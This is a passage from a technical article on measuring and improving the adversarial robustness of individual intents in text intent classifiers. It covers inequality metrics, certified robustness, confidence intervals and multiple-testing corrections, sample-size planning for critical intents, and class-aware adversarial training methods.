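The apparent gap of 25 points came from edits that changed the true intent. But the corrected figure may be too high, because a search that stopped at an invalid edit might have found a valid one if it had continued. It would be better to forbid invalid edits, such as swapping "on" and "off", and repeat the attack. Until then, robust recall against this search lies between the measured and corrected figures.

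### Summarising differences between intents

The full list of robust recalls is the most informative result, but comparing many classifiers requires summary measures. Shah and colleagues define four for their GF-Score, which they apply to scores for image classes. The same formulas work for the robust recalls $R_1, \ldots, R_K$ of $K$ intents, whose unweighted mean is $\bar{R}$:

$$\text{worst class} = \min_k R_k \qquad \text{range} = \max_k R_k - \min_k R_k$$

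$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} |R_i - R_j|}{2K^2 \bar{R}} \qquad \text{penalised mean} = \bar{R} - \lambda \times \text{range}$$

The range of robustness across intents is called the robustness gap. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average difference in robustness between two intents divided by twice the mean robustness. It is zero when all intents are equally robust. The number $\lambda$ sets how much a gap counts against a classifier, and Shah and colleagues use 0.5.

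Take five intents with robust recalls of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40. Their mean is 0.80, the worst class is 0.40 and the range is 0.55. The differences over the ten pairs of intents add up to 2.30. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the Gini coefficient is 4.60 / (2 × 25 × 0.80) = 0.115. The table compares this classifier, A, with three others:

| | Robust recalls | Mean | Range | Gini | Worst class | Penalised mean |
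|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.115 | 0.40 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.95, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.173 | 0.40 | 0.235 |
| C | 0.60 for every intent | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| D | 0.40 for every intent | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.400 |

A mean of 0.80 does not show that an attack breaks most utterances of one intent in A. The range and the worst-class robustness are the same for A and B, although B has four weak intents instead of one. D has a perfect range and Gini coefficient, although it is no better than A on any intent and worse on four. A's range would also improve if its strongest intent became less robust, with no gain on any other intent.

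The Gini coefficient also becomes less sensitive to a single weak intent as the number of intents grows. With four intents at 0.90 and one at 0.40, it is 0.10. With 149 at 0.90 and one at 0.40, it falls to 0.004. The worst-class score is 0.40 in both cases, but it does not reflect how important the weakest intent is. It is also sensitive to sampling error because it is based on the few test utterances of a single intent.

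Whether C is better than A is partly a value judgement. The penalised mean ranks C above A with $\lambda = 0.5$, but A above C for any $\lambda$ below about 0.36. Setting a minimum for the worst class, as Shah and colleagues also suggest, makes the judgement explicit. If every intent needs a robust recall of at least 0.50, only C passes out of the four.

### The smallest change that breaks each utterance

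All these measures are taken at one perturbation budget, and a different budget can reverse the ranking of two intents. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues instead find, for each image, the largest change (to within a small step) that provably cannot alter a classifier's correct decision. The values for all the images in a class form that class's robustness distribution.

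One study examined three networks that classify handwritten digits, using 100 test images per digit. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.012, two of the networks had almost equal robust accuracies, 94.8% and 93.9%. At 0.04, their accuracies fell to 40.4% and 71.9%. Within a network, the robustness distributions differed significantly between most pairs of digits. A network that was more robust than another on one digit could also be less robust on a different digit.

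For text, the equivalent is the smallest number of edits that changes the classifier's decision. If $b(x)$ is that number for utterance $x$, robust recall with a budget of $r$ edits is the share of the intent's utterances with $b(x) > r$. If the classifier gets $x$ wrong without any edits, $b(x) = 0$. Bosman and colleagues leave misclassified images out of their distributions but point out that they must be included when calculating robust recall.

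Here is an invented example for two intents with the same clean recall:

| Typos allowed | Robust recall of A | Robust recall of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |

Intent B would appear weaker than intent A in a test with one typo, but stronger in a test with two. This is because B has a group of very fragile utterances and a group of very robust ones, whereas most of A's utterances fail at the second typo.

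Finding the smallest number of typos that changes the classifier's decision requires trying every combination. "Open temperature" has about 120 possible single typos, which make roughly 7,000 pairs and 280,000 triples. At the 12 milliseconds per decision that Brom measured for Laya, testing a single utterance would take about a minute and a half for the pairs and nearly an hour for the triples. A greedy search is much faster but gives only an upper limit on the smallest number.

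Bosman and colleagues also measured how large a change it takes to move an image into one chosen class. For images of the digit 9, they found significant differences between many of the target classes. The same measurement for intents would give a robustness distribution for each cell of the flip matrix, so a developer could see how many typos it takes to turn a balance enquiry into "cancel card" specifically.

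### Certificates for images and for text

A failed attack proves nothing about the edits it did not try, whereas a certificate guarantees that no change within a stated limit alters the decision. GF-Score's confidence-based score is meant as such a certificate. For an image of class $y$, it is

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} \times \max\left\{p_y - \max_{j \neq y} p_j,\; 0\right\}$$

Shah and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the straight-line distance the image's pixel values must move before the prediction changes.

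The bound does not cover text edits, because the formula does not limit how far a single typo can move the encoded utterance. The formula can therefore give a high score to a decision that one typo changes. In Brom's audit, such decisions had a median probability of 0.9993, which would score about 1.25, almost the highest possible.

Certificates for text usually rely on randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered versions of a text and returns the most common label. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, creates these versions by replacing random words with similar ones. The guarantee holds because two texts that differ in only a few words produce many of the same altered versions, so a label that wins by a large enough majority for one text also wins for the other.

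Certificates of this kind often cover only substitutions. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, point out that inserting a single word makes such a guarantee void. Their method covers insertions, deletions and substitutions by deleting each word at random with probability $p$. If an attacker substitutes $r$ words, all of them disappear from a version with probability $p^r$, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. The attack can therefore affect at most a share $1 - p^r$ of the votes. At worst, it takes this share from the leading label and gives it to the runner-up. If their original vote shares are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the decision is safe as long as

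$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 \geq 2(1 - p^r)$$

The largest $r$ that satisfies this is the certified radius, and the proof gives the same radius for any mixture of the three kinds of edit. With $p = 0.8$ and vote shares of 97% and 1%, the radius is two words. Since the method counts whole words, a radius of two covers every possible misspelling of any two words. Because the vote shares are estimated from thousands of random versions, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. It applies only to the voting system, not to the original classifier.

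The median certified radius was two words on news items averaging 38 words, and clean accuracy on them fell from 94.8% to 93.3%. The median was eight words on articles averaging 385 words. The requests that intent classifiers handle are much shorter. If the method deletes 80% of the words, about 21% of the versions of a seven-word request are empty. The classifier assigns all of these to its default intent. Any other intent can then lead by at most 58 points, which certifies one word, while the default intent could reach three. Certified radii might therefore differ between intents partly because of the method.

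*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, because longer texts tolerate more deletion without losing accuracy. A lower rate would leave fewer short requests empty, but it would also limit the guarantee. At a rate of 50%, even a unanimous vote certifies the prediction against only a one-word change.

A certificate for arbitrary word substitutions also conflicts with correct classification when intents differ by a single word. A radius of one word for "switch on the lights" would guarantee that the system also labels "switch off the lights" as "lights on". Such intents therefore need a radius of zero, which is not a sign of fragility. Certificates restricted to synonyms avoid this conflict if their synonym lists exclude words that would change the intent.

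## Telling a real gap from sampling error

A test set contains only a few of the many ways people phrase each intent, so a different sample would give somewhat different robust recall for each intent, especially if the set is small. A tester who picks the weakest of many intents tends to pick one whose sampled utterances happened to be unusually easy to attack, so that intent usually looks weaker than it is.

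### The weakest of 150 equal intents

Suppose that a classifier has 150 intents, each with a true robust recall of 80%, and that a tester attacks 30 utterances per intent, the number in CLINC150's test set. On average, 24 of the 30 withstand the attack. The chance that only 18 or fewer do is

$$P(X \le 18) = \sum_{i=0}^{18} \binom{30}{i}\, 0.8^i\, 0.2^{30-i} = 0.0095$$

The chance of this is 0.95% for any one intent, but the chance that it happens to at least one of the 150 is $1 - (1 - 0.0095)^{150}$, or 76%. The observed robust recall averages 59% for the weakest intent and 96.5% for the strongest, so the test shows a robustness gap of about 37 points even though the true gap is zero.

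With ten intents instead of 150, the weakest intent's measured accuracy would average 68%. With all 150 intents but 300 utterances for each, it would average about 74%. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), which studies groups of images, describes the same fall in worst-group accuracy as the number of groups grows. It suggests measuring the few weakest groups instead of only the weakest, which gives a steadier figure, though chance still lowers it.

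Other measures of inequality have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 cases split evenly over 5 to 150 groups, which left 33 cases per group at the upper end. All six measures they tested overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. For the variance between groups, they derived its size:

$$\text{expected observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average sampling variance}$$

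In the example, the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 30 = 0.0053, so chance alone gives the observed recalls a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points.

### An interval for one intent

The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, shows which true recalls are compatible with an observed count. If $r$ of $n$ utterances withstand the attack, its 95% limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ are the solutions of

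$$P(X \ge r \mid p_L) = 0.025 \qquad P(X \le r \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

For 24 of 30, the interval runs from 61% to 92%. For 18 of 30, it runs from 41% to 77%, which excludes the example's true value of 80%. The interval is valid for an intent the tester chose beforehand, but not for one the tester chose because it ranked last among 150. *When the Judge Acts* (2026), an audit of image selection by a vision-language model, gives the same warning about intervals for its worst group.

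The common shortcut of taking the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is unreliable for small samples. If all 30 utterances withstand the attack, it gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations that such intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 test items, instead of the intended 95%. They prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one to the exact interval, which is usually wider than necessary. The Wilson interval for 24 out of 30 is 63% to 90%. For a critical intent, the exact interval's extra width is acceptable because it errs on the side of caution.

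What matters most for such an intent is how high its failure rate could be. A failure here is any utterance that the classifier gets wrong before or after the attack. If none of $n$ utterances fails, the one-sided 95% limit $q$ is the failure rate at which such a clean run would still have a 5% chance:

$$(1 - q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a classifier makes no errors on an intent's 30 test utterances in CLINC150, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for that intent, $q$, is still 9.5%. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 utterances without a failure, since $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 = 298.1$.

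### Testing whether intents differ

Before looking for weak intents, a tester can check whether the results are compatible with one robust recall for all of them. With $n$ utterances for each of $K$ intents, $r_k$ of which withstand the attack for intent $k$, and an overall recall of $\bar{R}$, the chi-square statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{(r_k - n\bar{R})^2}{n\bar{R}(1 - \bar{R})}$$

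It averages about $K - 1$ if all intents share one rate. Take five intents for which 27, 26, 25, 24 and 18 of 30 utterances withstand the attack. The mean is 24, the squared deviations add up to 50, and the statistic is 50 / 4.8 = 10.4. If the intents shared one rate, a value this high would have a probability of 3.4%, so the intents probably differ. (The approximation is poor when an intent has fewer than about five expected failures. Simulating the shared rate is then safer.)

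This test does not show which intent is weak. To find out, the tester can compare each intent with the other four combined. For the intent with 18, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.004, the chance of a difference at least this extreme if the rates were equal. The intent with 27 has a p-value of 0.20, and the other three have higher p-values.

Testing 150 equally vulnerable intents at the 5% level would produce 7.5 false alarms on average. Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. It orders the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In the example, the smallest p-value, 0.004, is below 0.05/5 = 0.01, so the intent with 18 is significantly weaker. The next, 0.20, exceeds 0.05/4 = 0.0125,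 so the procedure stops.

With 150 intents, Holm's first threshold is 0.05/150 = 0.00033, and 18 correct out of 30 would no longer be significant. Even if the tester knew that the usual rate was 80%, an intent's result would be significant only with 15 or fewer correct. An intent with a true robust recall of 60% has an 18% chance of scoring that low. With 30 utterances per intent, Holm's correction therefore misses most intents whose true recall is 20 points below the rest, so finding no significant differences is poor evidence that there are none.

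### Partial pooling

Partial pooling improves the estimates for all intents together by pulling each observed recall towards the mean:

$$\tilde{R}_k = \bar{R} + w\,(R_k - \bar{R}) \qquad w = \frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{true variance} + \text{sampling variance}}$$

Suppose the 150 intents have a mean observed recall of 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 0.0100). Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.0053, as Lum and colleagues do, leaves a true variance of 0.0047, so $w$ is 0.47. An intent observed at 50% has a pooled estimate of 66%, and one observed at 95% has a pooled estimate of 87%. If the standard deviation were 7.3 points, $w$ would be zero and every intent's estimate would be 80%.

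Medical statisticians use the same idea for small groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites simulations in which shrinkage substantially reduced the mean squared error across subgroups. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) uses a version for counts, in which the log-odds of the subgroups follow a normal distribution. In its example with ten subgroups, pooling made each estimate as precise as one based on 54 to 78 observations, well above the actual number in each subgroup.

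A method with a lower average error can still have a larger error for an exceptional intent. If the true recall of the intent observed at 50% is also 50%, pooling overstates it by 16 points. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) compares ways of estimating opinions from small surveys. The worst subgroup estimate was off by 49.5 points with partial pooling and 66.5 points with direct estimates, but a method that did poorly on average error had a worst error of 42.4 points.

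Pooling pulls the estimates with the least data furthest towards the mean, so it is most useful for deciding which intents to investigate when they have unequal numbers of test utterances, as in MASSIVE. When the numbers are equal, the simple formula leaves the ranking unchanged. Whether a critical intent meets a safety requirement should depend on its own count rather than the pooled estimate.

### Confirming a weak intent

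A tester should choose a suspected weak intent on one set of utterances and estimate its robust recall on another. Suppose the tester splits the data for the 150 equal intents into two halves, each with 15 utterances per intent. The weakest intent on the first half averages 50% there but 80% on the second half, because its low score came from sampling error, whereas a truly weak intent would score low on both.

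Fifteen utterances are too few for a useful estimate, so it is better to collect new ones for the suspected intent. If 60 of 100 new utterances withstand the attack, the exact interval is 50% to 70%. The tester doesn't need to correct for 150 intents because this second test covers only one. If other writers supply the new utterances, the tester can also see whether the weakness came from a few odd or mislabeled texts in the original set.

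Brom labels a claim confirmatory if a preregistration fixed it, registered if the analysis was written before the runs, and exploratory if the analysis was written after the data were seen or was not registered. By this standard, when someone notices a weak intent in a table of results, the claim that it is weak is exploratory until new data confirm it.

The tester should also retrain the classifier with several random seeds, because the weakness may belong to one training run. But ten runs on the same 30 utterances are not equivalent to a test on 300 different utterances. Averaging the worst result from each run also leaves the selection effect in place. With 150 equally vulnerable intents, the weakest intent in each run averages 59%, and averaging over more runs doesn't change that. Averaging each intent's results over the runs before choosing the weakest reduces the noise from training,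 but not the noise from the sample of utterances.

Repeated splits of one dataset overlap, which makes their results dependent as well. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) uses 100 splits with 50 seeds each and does not treat the 5,000 results as independent. Its approximate standard error, where $S^2$ is the variance of the results between splits, is

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right) S^2}$$

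If the test set is a quarter the size of the training set, this is about five times the standard error for 100 independent results.

Finally, the tester should repeat the measurement with a second attack, because the weakest intent may differ between attacks.

### Perturbed versions of one utterance

Twenty misspelled versions of "cancel the alarm" share the same few words, so a classifier that fails on one is likely to fail on others. If a tester makes $m$ versions of each of $n$ utterances and the results for two versions of the same utterance have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

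$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With 30 utterances, 20 versions of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 600 results are worth 57. At an average score of 80%, the standard error is then 5.3 points instead of the 1.6 points that 600 independent results would give. Robust recall avoids this problem because each utterance counts only once, as a success or a failure. The average score over all versions does not.

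Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found an effect of similar size in DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error was 3.05 times as large when he accounted for the grouping of questions by passage.

Resampling can account for the grouping by treating each utterance as the unit. For an intent with 30 utterances, the tester draws 30 of them at random with replacement, keeps all versions of each one together, recomputes the score and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. *When the Judge Acts* resamples prompts in the same way, with 10,000 repetitions. Resampling by writer is safer if one person wrote several of the utterances, as is likely in crowdsourced datasets.

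This method, the bootstrap, also has limits. If all 30 utterances withstand the attack, every resample gives 100%, so the interval has zero width. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) finds that bootstrap intervals for small subgroups are typically off-centre and too narrow. The bootstrap does worse on measures of inequality, because resampling adds more noise to data that is already noisy. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 cases, all with a true rate of 80%. In 1,000 repetitions, the 95% bootstrap interval for the variance between groups never contained the true value, zero. After they subtracted both sources of noise, the interval contained zero 99.7% of the time.

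### How well published claims hold up

A study of spoken drone commands provides direct evidence on intents. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic speech for 13 intents, some of it with background noise, and passed the transcripts to a small language model. The model did far worse on "zoom" than on any other intent, while its accuracy on "altitude" was nearly perfect even with noise. The speech recogniser had often transcribed "zoom" as similar words such as "some".

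The study gives no confidence intervals or significance tests for these differences. If its 10,000 iterations were spread evenly, each intent had about 770, enough to estimate an accuracy of 80% to within three points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for a large gap. However, all the speech came from 14 voice samples, and Ameri and colleagues attribute part of the problem with "zoom" to differences between accents, so the uncertainty depends more on the number of voices than on the number of iterations. The errors also came from speech recognition, so the result may not apply to typed messages.

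The main gaps between classes found on images are much too large to be sampling error. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. If all ten classes had a true robust accuracy of 50%, the weakest would fall about 2.4 points below the mean by chance. In the robust model of Benz and colleagues, "cat" was more than 30 points below the mean. Later studies of other models also found large gaps, although many reused the same test images.

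Chance matters more for the 80-point gap that Tian and colleagues report on ImageNet, where the standard test set has only 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. Their graph shows 12 randomly chosen classes. If all classes had a true robust accuracy of 50%, chance alone would produce an average gap of 23 points among 12 classes and 46 among 1,000. Either way, much of the reported gap must be real, but its exact size is uncertain.

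Bosman and colleagues tested whether the robustness distributions of each pair of digits differed, at the 5% significance level, and they mention no correction for the 45 comparisons per network. In the results they print for one network's test images, 36 of the 45 pairs differ significantly. With Holm's correction, 29 still do, so their general conclusion stands.

Shah and colleagues give explicit error bounds for GF-Score. Each image's score lies between 0 and $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.25. For $K$ classes with $n$ images each, Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees with probability $1 - \delta$ that every class average is within

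$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln(2K/\delta)}{4n}}$$

of its true value. With ten classes, 1,000 images per class and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.069. The gap between the strongest and weakest class can be off by twice as much, or 0.137. Three of the 17 CIFAR-10 models have gaps of 0.111, 0.121 and 0.127, so the bound does not rule out a true gap of zero for them.

The bound does not establish which class is weakest in any single CIFAR-10 model either, because the largest difference between the weakest class and the next weakest is 0.118, also below 0.137. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable scores possible, so the real errors are probably much smaller than the bound.

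For ImageNet, with 50 images per class, Shah and colleagues give a bound of about 0.35 on the gap from sampling error, but their formula gives 0.82 for 1,000 classes. The reported gaps, between 1.13 and 1.23, exceed both figures. Their finding that two models have a class with zero certified robustness is less certain, because it rests on the lowest of 1,000 averages, each from 50 images.

The same inequality is of little use for most intent datasets. With 150 intents and 30 utterances per intent, it gives each intent's robust recall a margin of 38 points in either direction.

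### How many utterances to collect for a critical intent

For a rare, critical intent such as reporting an emergency, a tester can decide the number in advance:

1. Set the highest acceptable failure rate under a named attack and perturbation budget, for example 5%, and the confidence required, for example 95%.
2. Decide how many failures the test may contain. The table gives the number of utterances needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below the limit.

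| Highest acceptable failure rate | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |

3. Check that a good classifier is likely to pass. If the true failure rate is 2% and the limit is 5%, a test of 59 utterances with no failures allowed passes only 30% of the time. With 153 utterances and up to three failures it passes 63% of the time, and with 234 utterances and up to six failures, 81%.
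4. Estimate how long collection will take. In a service where 20 of every 1,000 messages report an emergency, finding 234 of them takes about 11,700 messages. If that is too slow, ask many different people to write some, and report those results separately from the results on real messages.
5. Count only separately written utterances towards the total. Misspelled versions and near-copies add nothing to it.
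6. Keep these utterances out of training and out of the choice of attack. Run the test once at the planned size, because adding utterances after a failure until the result looks acceptable makes the stated confidence invalid.
7. If there are too few utterances, report the limit that they do support. With 20 utterances and no failures, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

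## Training methods that protect the weakest intents

Once a tester confirms that an intent is weak, a developer can change the training method, the training data or the list of intents. Most training methods designed for weak classes are variants of adversarial training, and the evidence for them comes from image classification. The defences researchers have tried on text are mostly meant to raise average performance.

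### Why the average loss neglects weak classes

Adversarial training shows the classifier attacked versions of its training examples. If $S(x_i)$ is the set of permitted changes to example $x_i$, $y_i$ its correct class, $\ell$ the loss and $\theta$ the weights of the classifier $f$, training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y_i)$$

The inner maximum is the most damaging version of each example. In practice, training alternates between attacking a batch of examples and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions.

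A single class has little influence on the average loss. With 150 equally common intents, lowering one intent's loss by 0.9 improves the average as much as lowering every other intent's loss by 0.006. Rare intents have even less influence. In MASSIVE, the largest intent has about 200 times the weight of the smallest. As the two-class example showed, robust training can improve the average while the weaker class gets worse.

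Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, write the general remedy as a weighted sum,

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k R_k(\theta) \qquad w_k \geq 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

where $R_k$ is the average loss of class $k$ under attack. Many class-aware methods differ mainly in how they set the weights $w_k$, while others change the attack or the labels.

### Weights and attack strength for each class

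Fair Robust Learning, from Xu, Liu and colleagues, splits a class's error under attack into its clean error $C_i$ and its boundary error $B_i$, the share of examples that the model classifies correctly until an attack changes the answer. It starts from a model that has already had adversarial training and repeats three steps:

1. Measure $C_i$ and $B_i$ for each class on validation data, along with the averages $\bar{C}$ and $\bar{B}$.
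2. Update two multipliers per class, where $\tau$ is the permitted excess over the average and $\alpha$ the step size:

$$\phi_i \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \phi_i + \alpha (C_i - \bar{C} - \tau)\} \qquad \psi_i \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \psi_i + \alpha (B_i - \bar{B} - \tau)\}$$

3. Train the model to minimise the following, where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise:

$$\bar{C} + \bar{B} + \sum_i \phi_i (C_i - \bar{C} - \tau)^+ + \sum_i \psi_i (B_i - \bar{B} - \tau)^+$$

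The process ends when no class's error exceeds the average error by more than $\tau$. On CIFAR-10, the weakest class began with a clean error of 33.8%, against an average of 15.5%. With $\tau$ at 5 points and $\alpha$ at 0.05, its multiplier $\phi_i$ rises by 0.05 × 0.133, or about 0.0067, in the first round. Each of the ten classes has a weight of 0.1 in the average, so about fifteen such rounds would double the weakest class's weight.

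Larger weights did not reduce boundary errors enough. When Xu, Liu and colleagues raised the weight of boundary errors for "deer" alone, those errors fell but the clean error of the class rose. Attacking "deer" images more strongly during training reduced the boundary error without this side effect. A second version of the method therefore adjusts the attack strength $\varepsilon_i$ of each class:

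$$\varepsilon_i \leftarrow \varepsilon_i \exp\left(\alpha (B_i - \tau)\right)$$

This rule does not subtract the average, so the attack grows stronger for every class whose boundary error exceeds $\tau$, and it grows fastest for the weakest classes. The attack's strength is capped at twice the level used in testing.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $\tau$ at 5 points. TRADES is another form of adversarial training, set here to favour robustness over clean accuracy. The weakest class may differ between cells.

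| Training | Clean, average | Clean, weakest | Attacked, average | Attacked, weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| TRADES | 80.4% | 60.9% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| Fair Robust Learning, weights | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| Fair Robust Learning, attack strength | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| Fair Robust Learning, both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

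TRADES has the highest average accuracy under attack, but its accuracy on its weakest class is 8 points lower than the combined method's. Improving overall robustness is therefore not enough to protect the weakest class. Even the combined method misclassifies its weakest class about 70% of the time.

Later methods adjust the same two quantities. Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training trains the model from scratch and sets each class's attack strength and regularisation from that class's robust accuracy on validation data. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* that another method, DAFA, shifts robustness between similar classes.

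### From the average to the worst class

Worst-class training replaces the average with the largest class loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_k R_k(\theta)$$

Two training methods, WAT and CFOL, use the Hedge algorithm, which multiplies each class's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with that class's loss.

In the earlier example with a compact and a scattered class, the boundary that minimises the larger error rate gives both classes an error rate of 15.9% under attack, compared with an average of 14.6% after ordinary robust training. The scattered class's error rate falls by 5.6 points, while the compact class's rises by 8.1.

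*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) calls direct optimisation for the worst mixture of classes overly pessimistic and notes that the result is often no better than ordinary adversarial training. One remedy is to limit how far the weights may move from equality. Zhi and colleagues do this in Class Optimal Distribution Adversarial Training, measuring the distance with the chi-square divergence. If $K \sum_k (w_k - 1/K)^2$ may be at most $\eta$, the weights that maximise the total loss are

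$$w_k = \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \sqrt{\eta}\,\frac{R_k - \bar{R}}{s}\right)$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation of the class losses, provided that no weight is negative. Training then minimises $\bar{R} + \sqrt{\eta}\, s$, the average loss plus a penalty for differences between classes. For five classes with losses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60 and $\eta = 0.25$, the weakest class has a weight of 0.40 and the strongest 0.13. Because the weights follow from a formula, the method can optimise them together with the model instead of in a separate step.

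### Labels, targets and the confusion matrix

Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation changes the labels instead of the weights. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1, while a soft label might give it 0.8 and divide the other 0.2 equally among the remaining classes. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the label, so the label sets a target for the margin. With ten classes, the soft label in this example sets a target margin of ln(0.8/0.0222), or 3.6.

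In a pilot on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues raised the target probability of the correct class to 0.95 for weak classes and lowered it to 0.65 for strong ones, giving target margins of 5.1 and 2.8. Accuracy under attack rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1% for the two weakest classes, while the average barely changed, from 52.12% to 52.36%. The full method takes soft labels from a larger teacher model and sharpens them for classes where the smaller model makes more errors.

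Balance Adversarial Training, from Sun, Xu and colleagues, adapts the attack to each example by stopping as soon as the prediction changes. It then trains the model on the last version of the example that the model classified correctly and the first that it misclassified. A second loss term pushes the predictions for these two versions towards equal probabilities for all classes, so that no class attracts most of the errors. Sun, Xu and colleagues report that the method scores 5 to 10 points higher than other methods on the weakest class while preserving average accuracy and robustness.

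*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a weakness in methods that set weights by performance on the training set. In the paper's CIFAR-10 model, the class with the worst robust accuracy on training images was not the worst on test images, so extra weight can go to the wrong class. Fine-tuning with Fair Robust Learning or the 2024 fairness-aware method made the class accuracies on the two sets agree even less.

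Their alternative penalises the spectral norm, or largest singular value, of the matrix of error rates under attack. They prove that the worst class's error is at most a multiple of this norm plus a term that depends on the model and the amount of data. In the invented bank example, the errors in the flip matrix have a spectral norm of 0.45, mostly because of the "lost card" column. The penalty would therefore act more strongly on an intent that attracts errors from several others than on a weak intent whose errors are spread thinly over many other intents.

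None of the three methods from 2025 is clearly best. Each paper reports better results than earlier methods, but Zhi and colleagues introduce a "fairness elasticity coefficient" to compare methods, while Zhao and colleagues use a normalised standard deviation. Neither measure alone shows how robust the weakest class is.

### What has to change for text

The inner maximisation is harder for text because the edits are discrete. At the speed Brom measured for Laya, a greedy search for one typo in each of its 11,274 Portuguese training utterances would take about four and a half hours per pass, even if every utterance were very short. Parallel processing would shorten this, and developers can also estimate the effect of edits from gradients or prepare attacked texts in advance.

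An attack budget of one typo can't be raised by 5%, but a developer could allow a second typo in a growing share of the weak intent's utterances. Stronger word substitutions would be risky because they can change an utterance's intent while training keeps the original label, as when "switch on the lights" becomes "switch off the lights". Wrong labels are most likely for overlapping intents, which also seem to need the strongest attacks.

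Soft labels avoid both problems because their probabilities can change gradually without altering the text. Balance Adversarial Training also suits a greedy typo search, which already produces the last correctly classified version of a query and the first misclassified one. Its equal-probability target makes less sense for intents, because a damaged "failed top-up" query is much more likely to mean "reverted top-up" than to be a request for a joke.

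Intent datasets also have far fewer examples per class. Xu, Liu and colleagues set aside 300 validation images per class, but CLINC150 has only about 120 training and validation utterances per intent. The bound of Jin and colleagues requires the number of training examples per class to be more than eight times the number of classes, which means more than 80 per class for CIFAR-10 but more than 1,200 per intent for a system with 150 intents. A developer could still use the penalty without the guarantee. With as few examples as CLINC150 has, sampling error can make an average intent look weak, and class-aware training would then give it extra weight needlessly.

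The step size also needs to change. With 150 intents, each starts with a weight of 0.0067, so the first update in the CIFAR-10 example would double an intent's weight if no other intent exceeded the limit.

### Defences tested on text

In *Semi-supervised Adversarial Text Generation based on Seq2Seq models*, Amazon researchers Le, Le and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial training on a voice assistant. They looked for pairs of similar requests that the classifier had labelled differently and kept those that a second model judged to be paraphrases. They trained a text generator on these pairs, used it to alter the training requests, and added the successful alterations to the training data.

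For the German assistant, accuracy on altered test requests rose by 70 points from about 15%, while accuracy on ordinary ones fell by one point. The results by domain are the closest thing to evidence on individual intents:

| Domain | Change on ordinary requests | Change on altered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0 | +74 |
| Books | −1.1 | +61 |
| Calendar | −2.1 | +63 |
| Shopping | −1.0 | +73 |
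| Notification | +7.6 | +80 |

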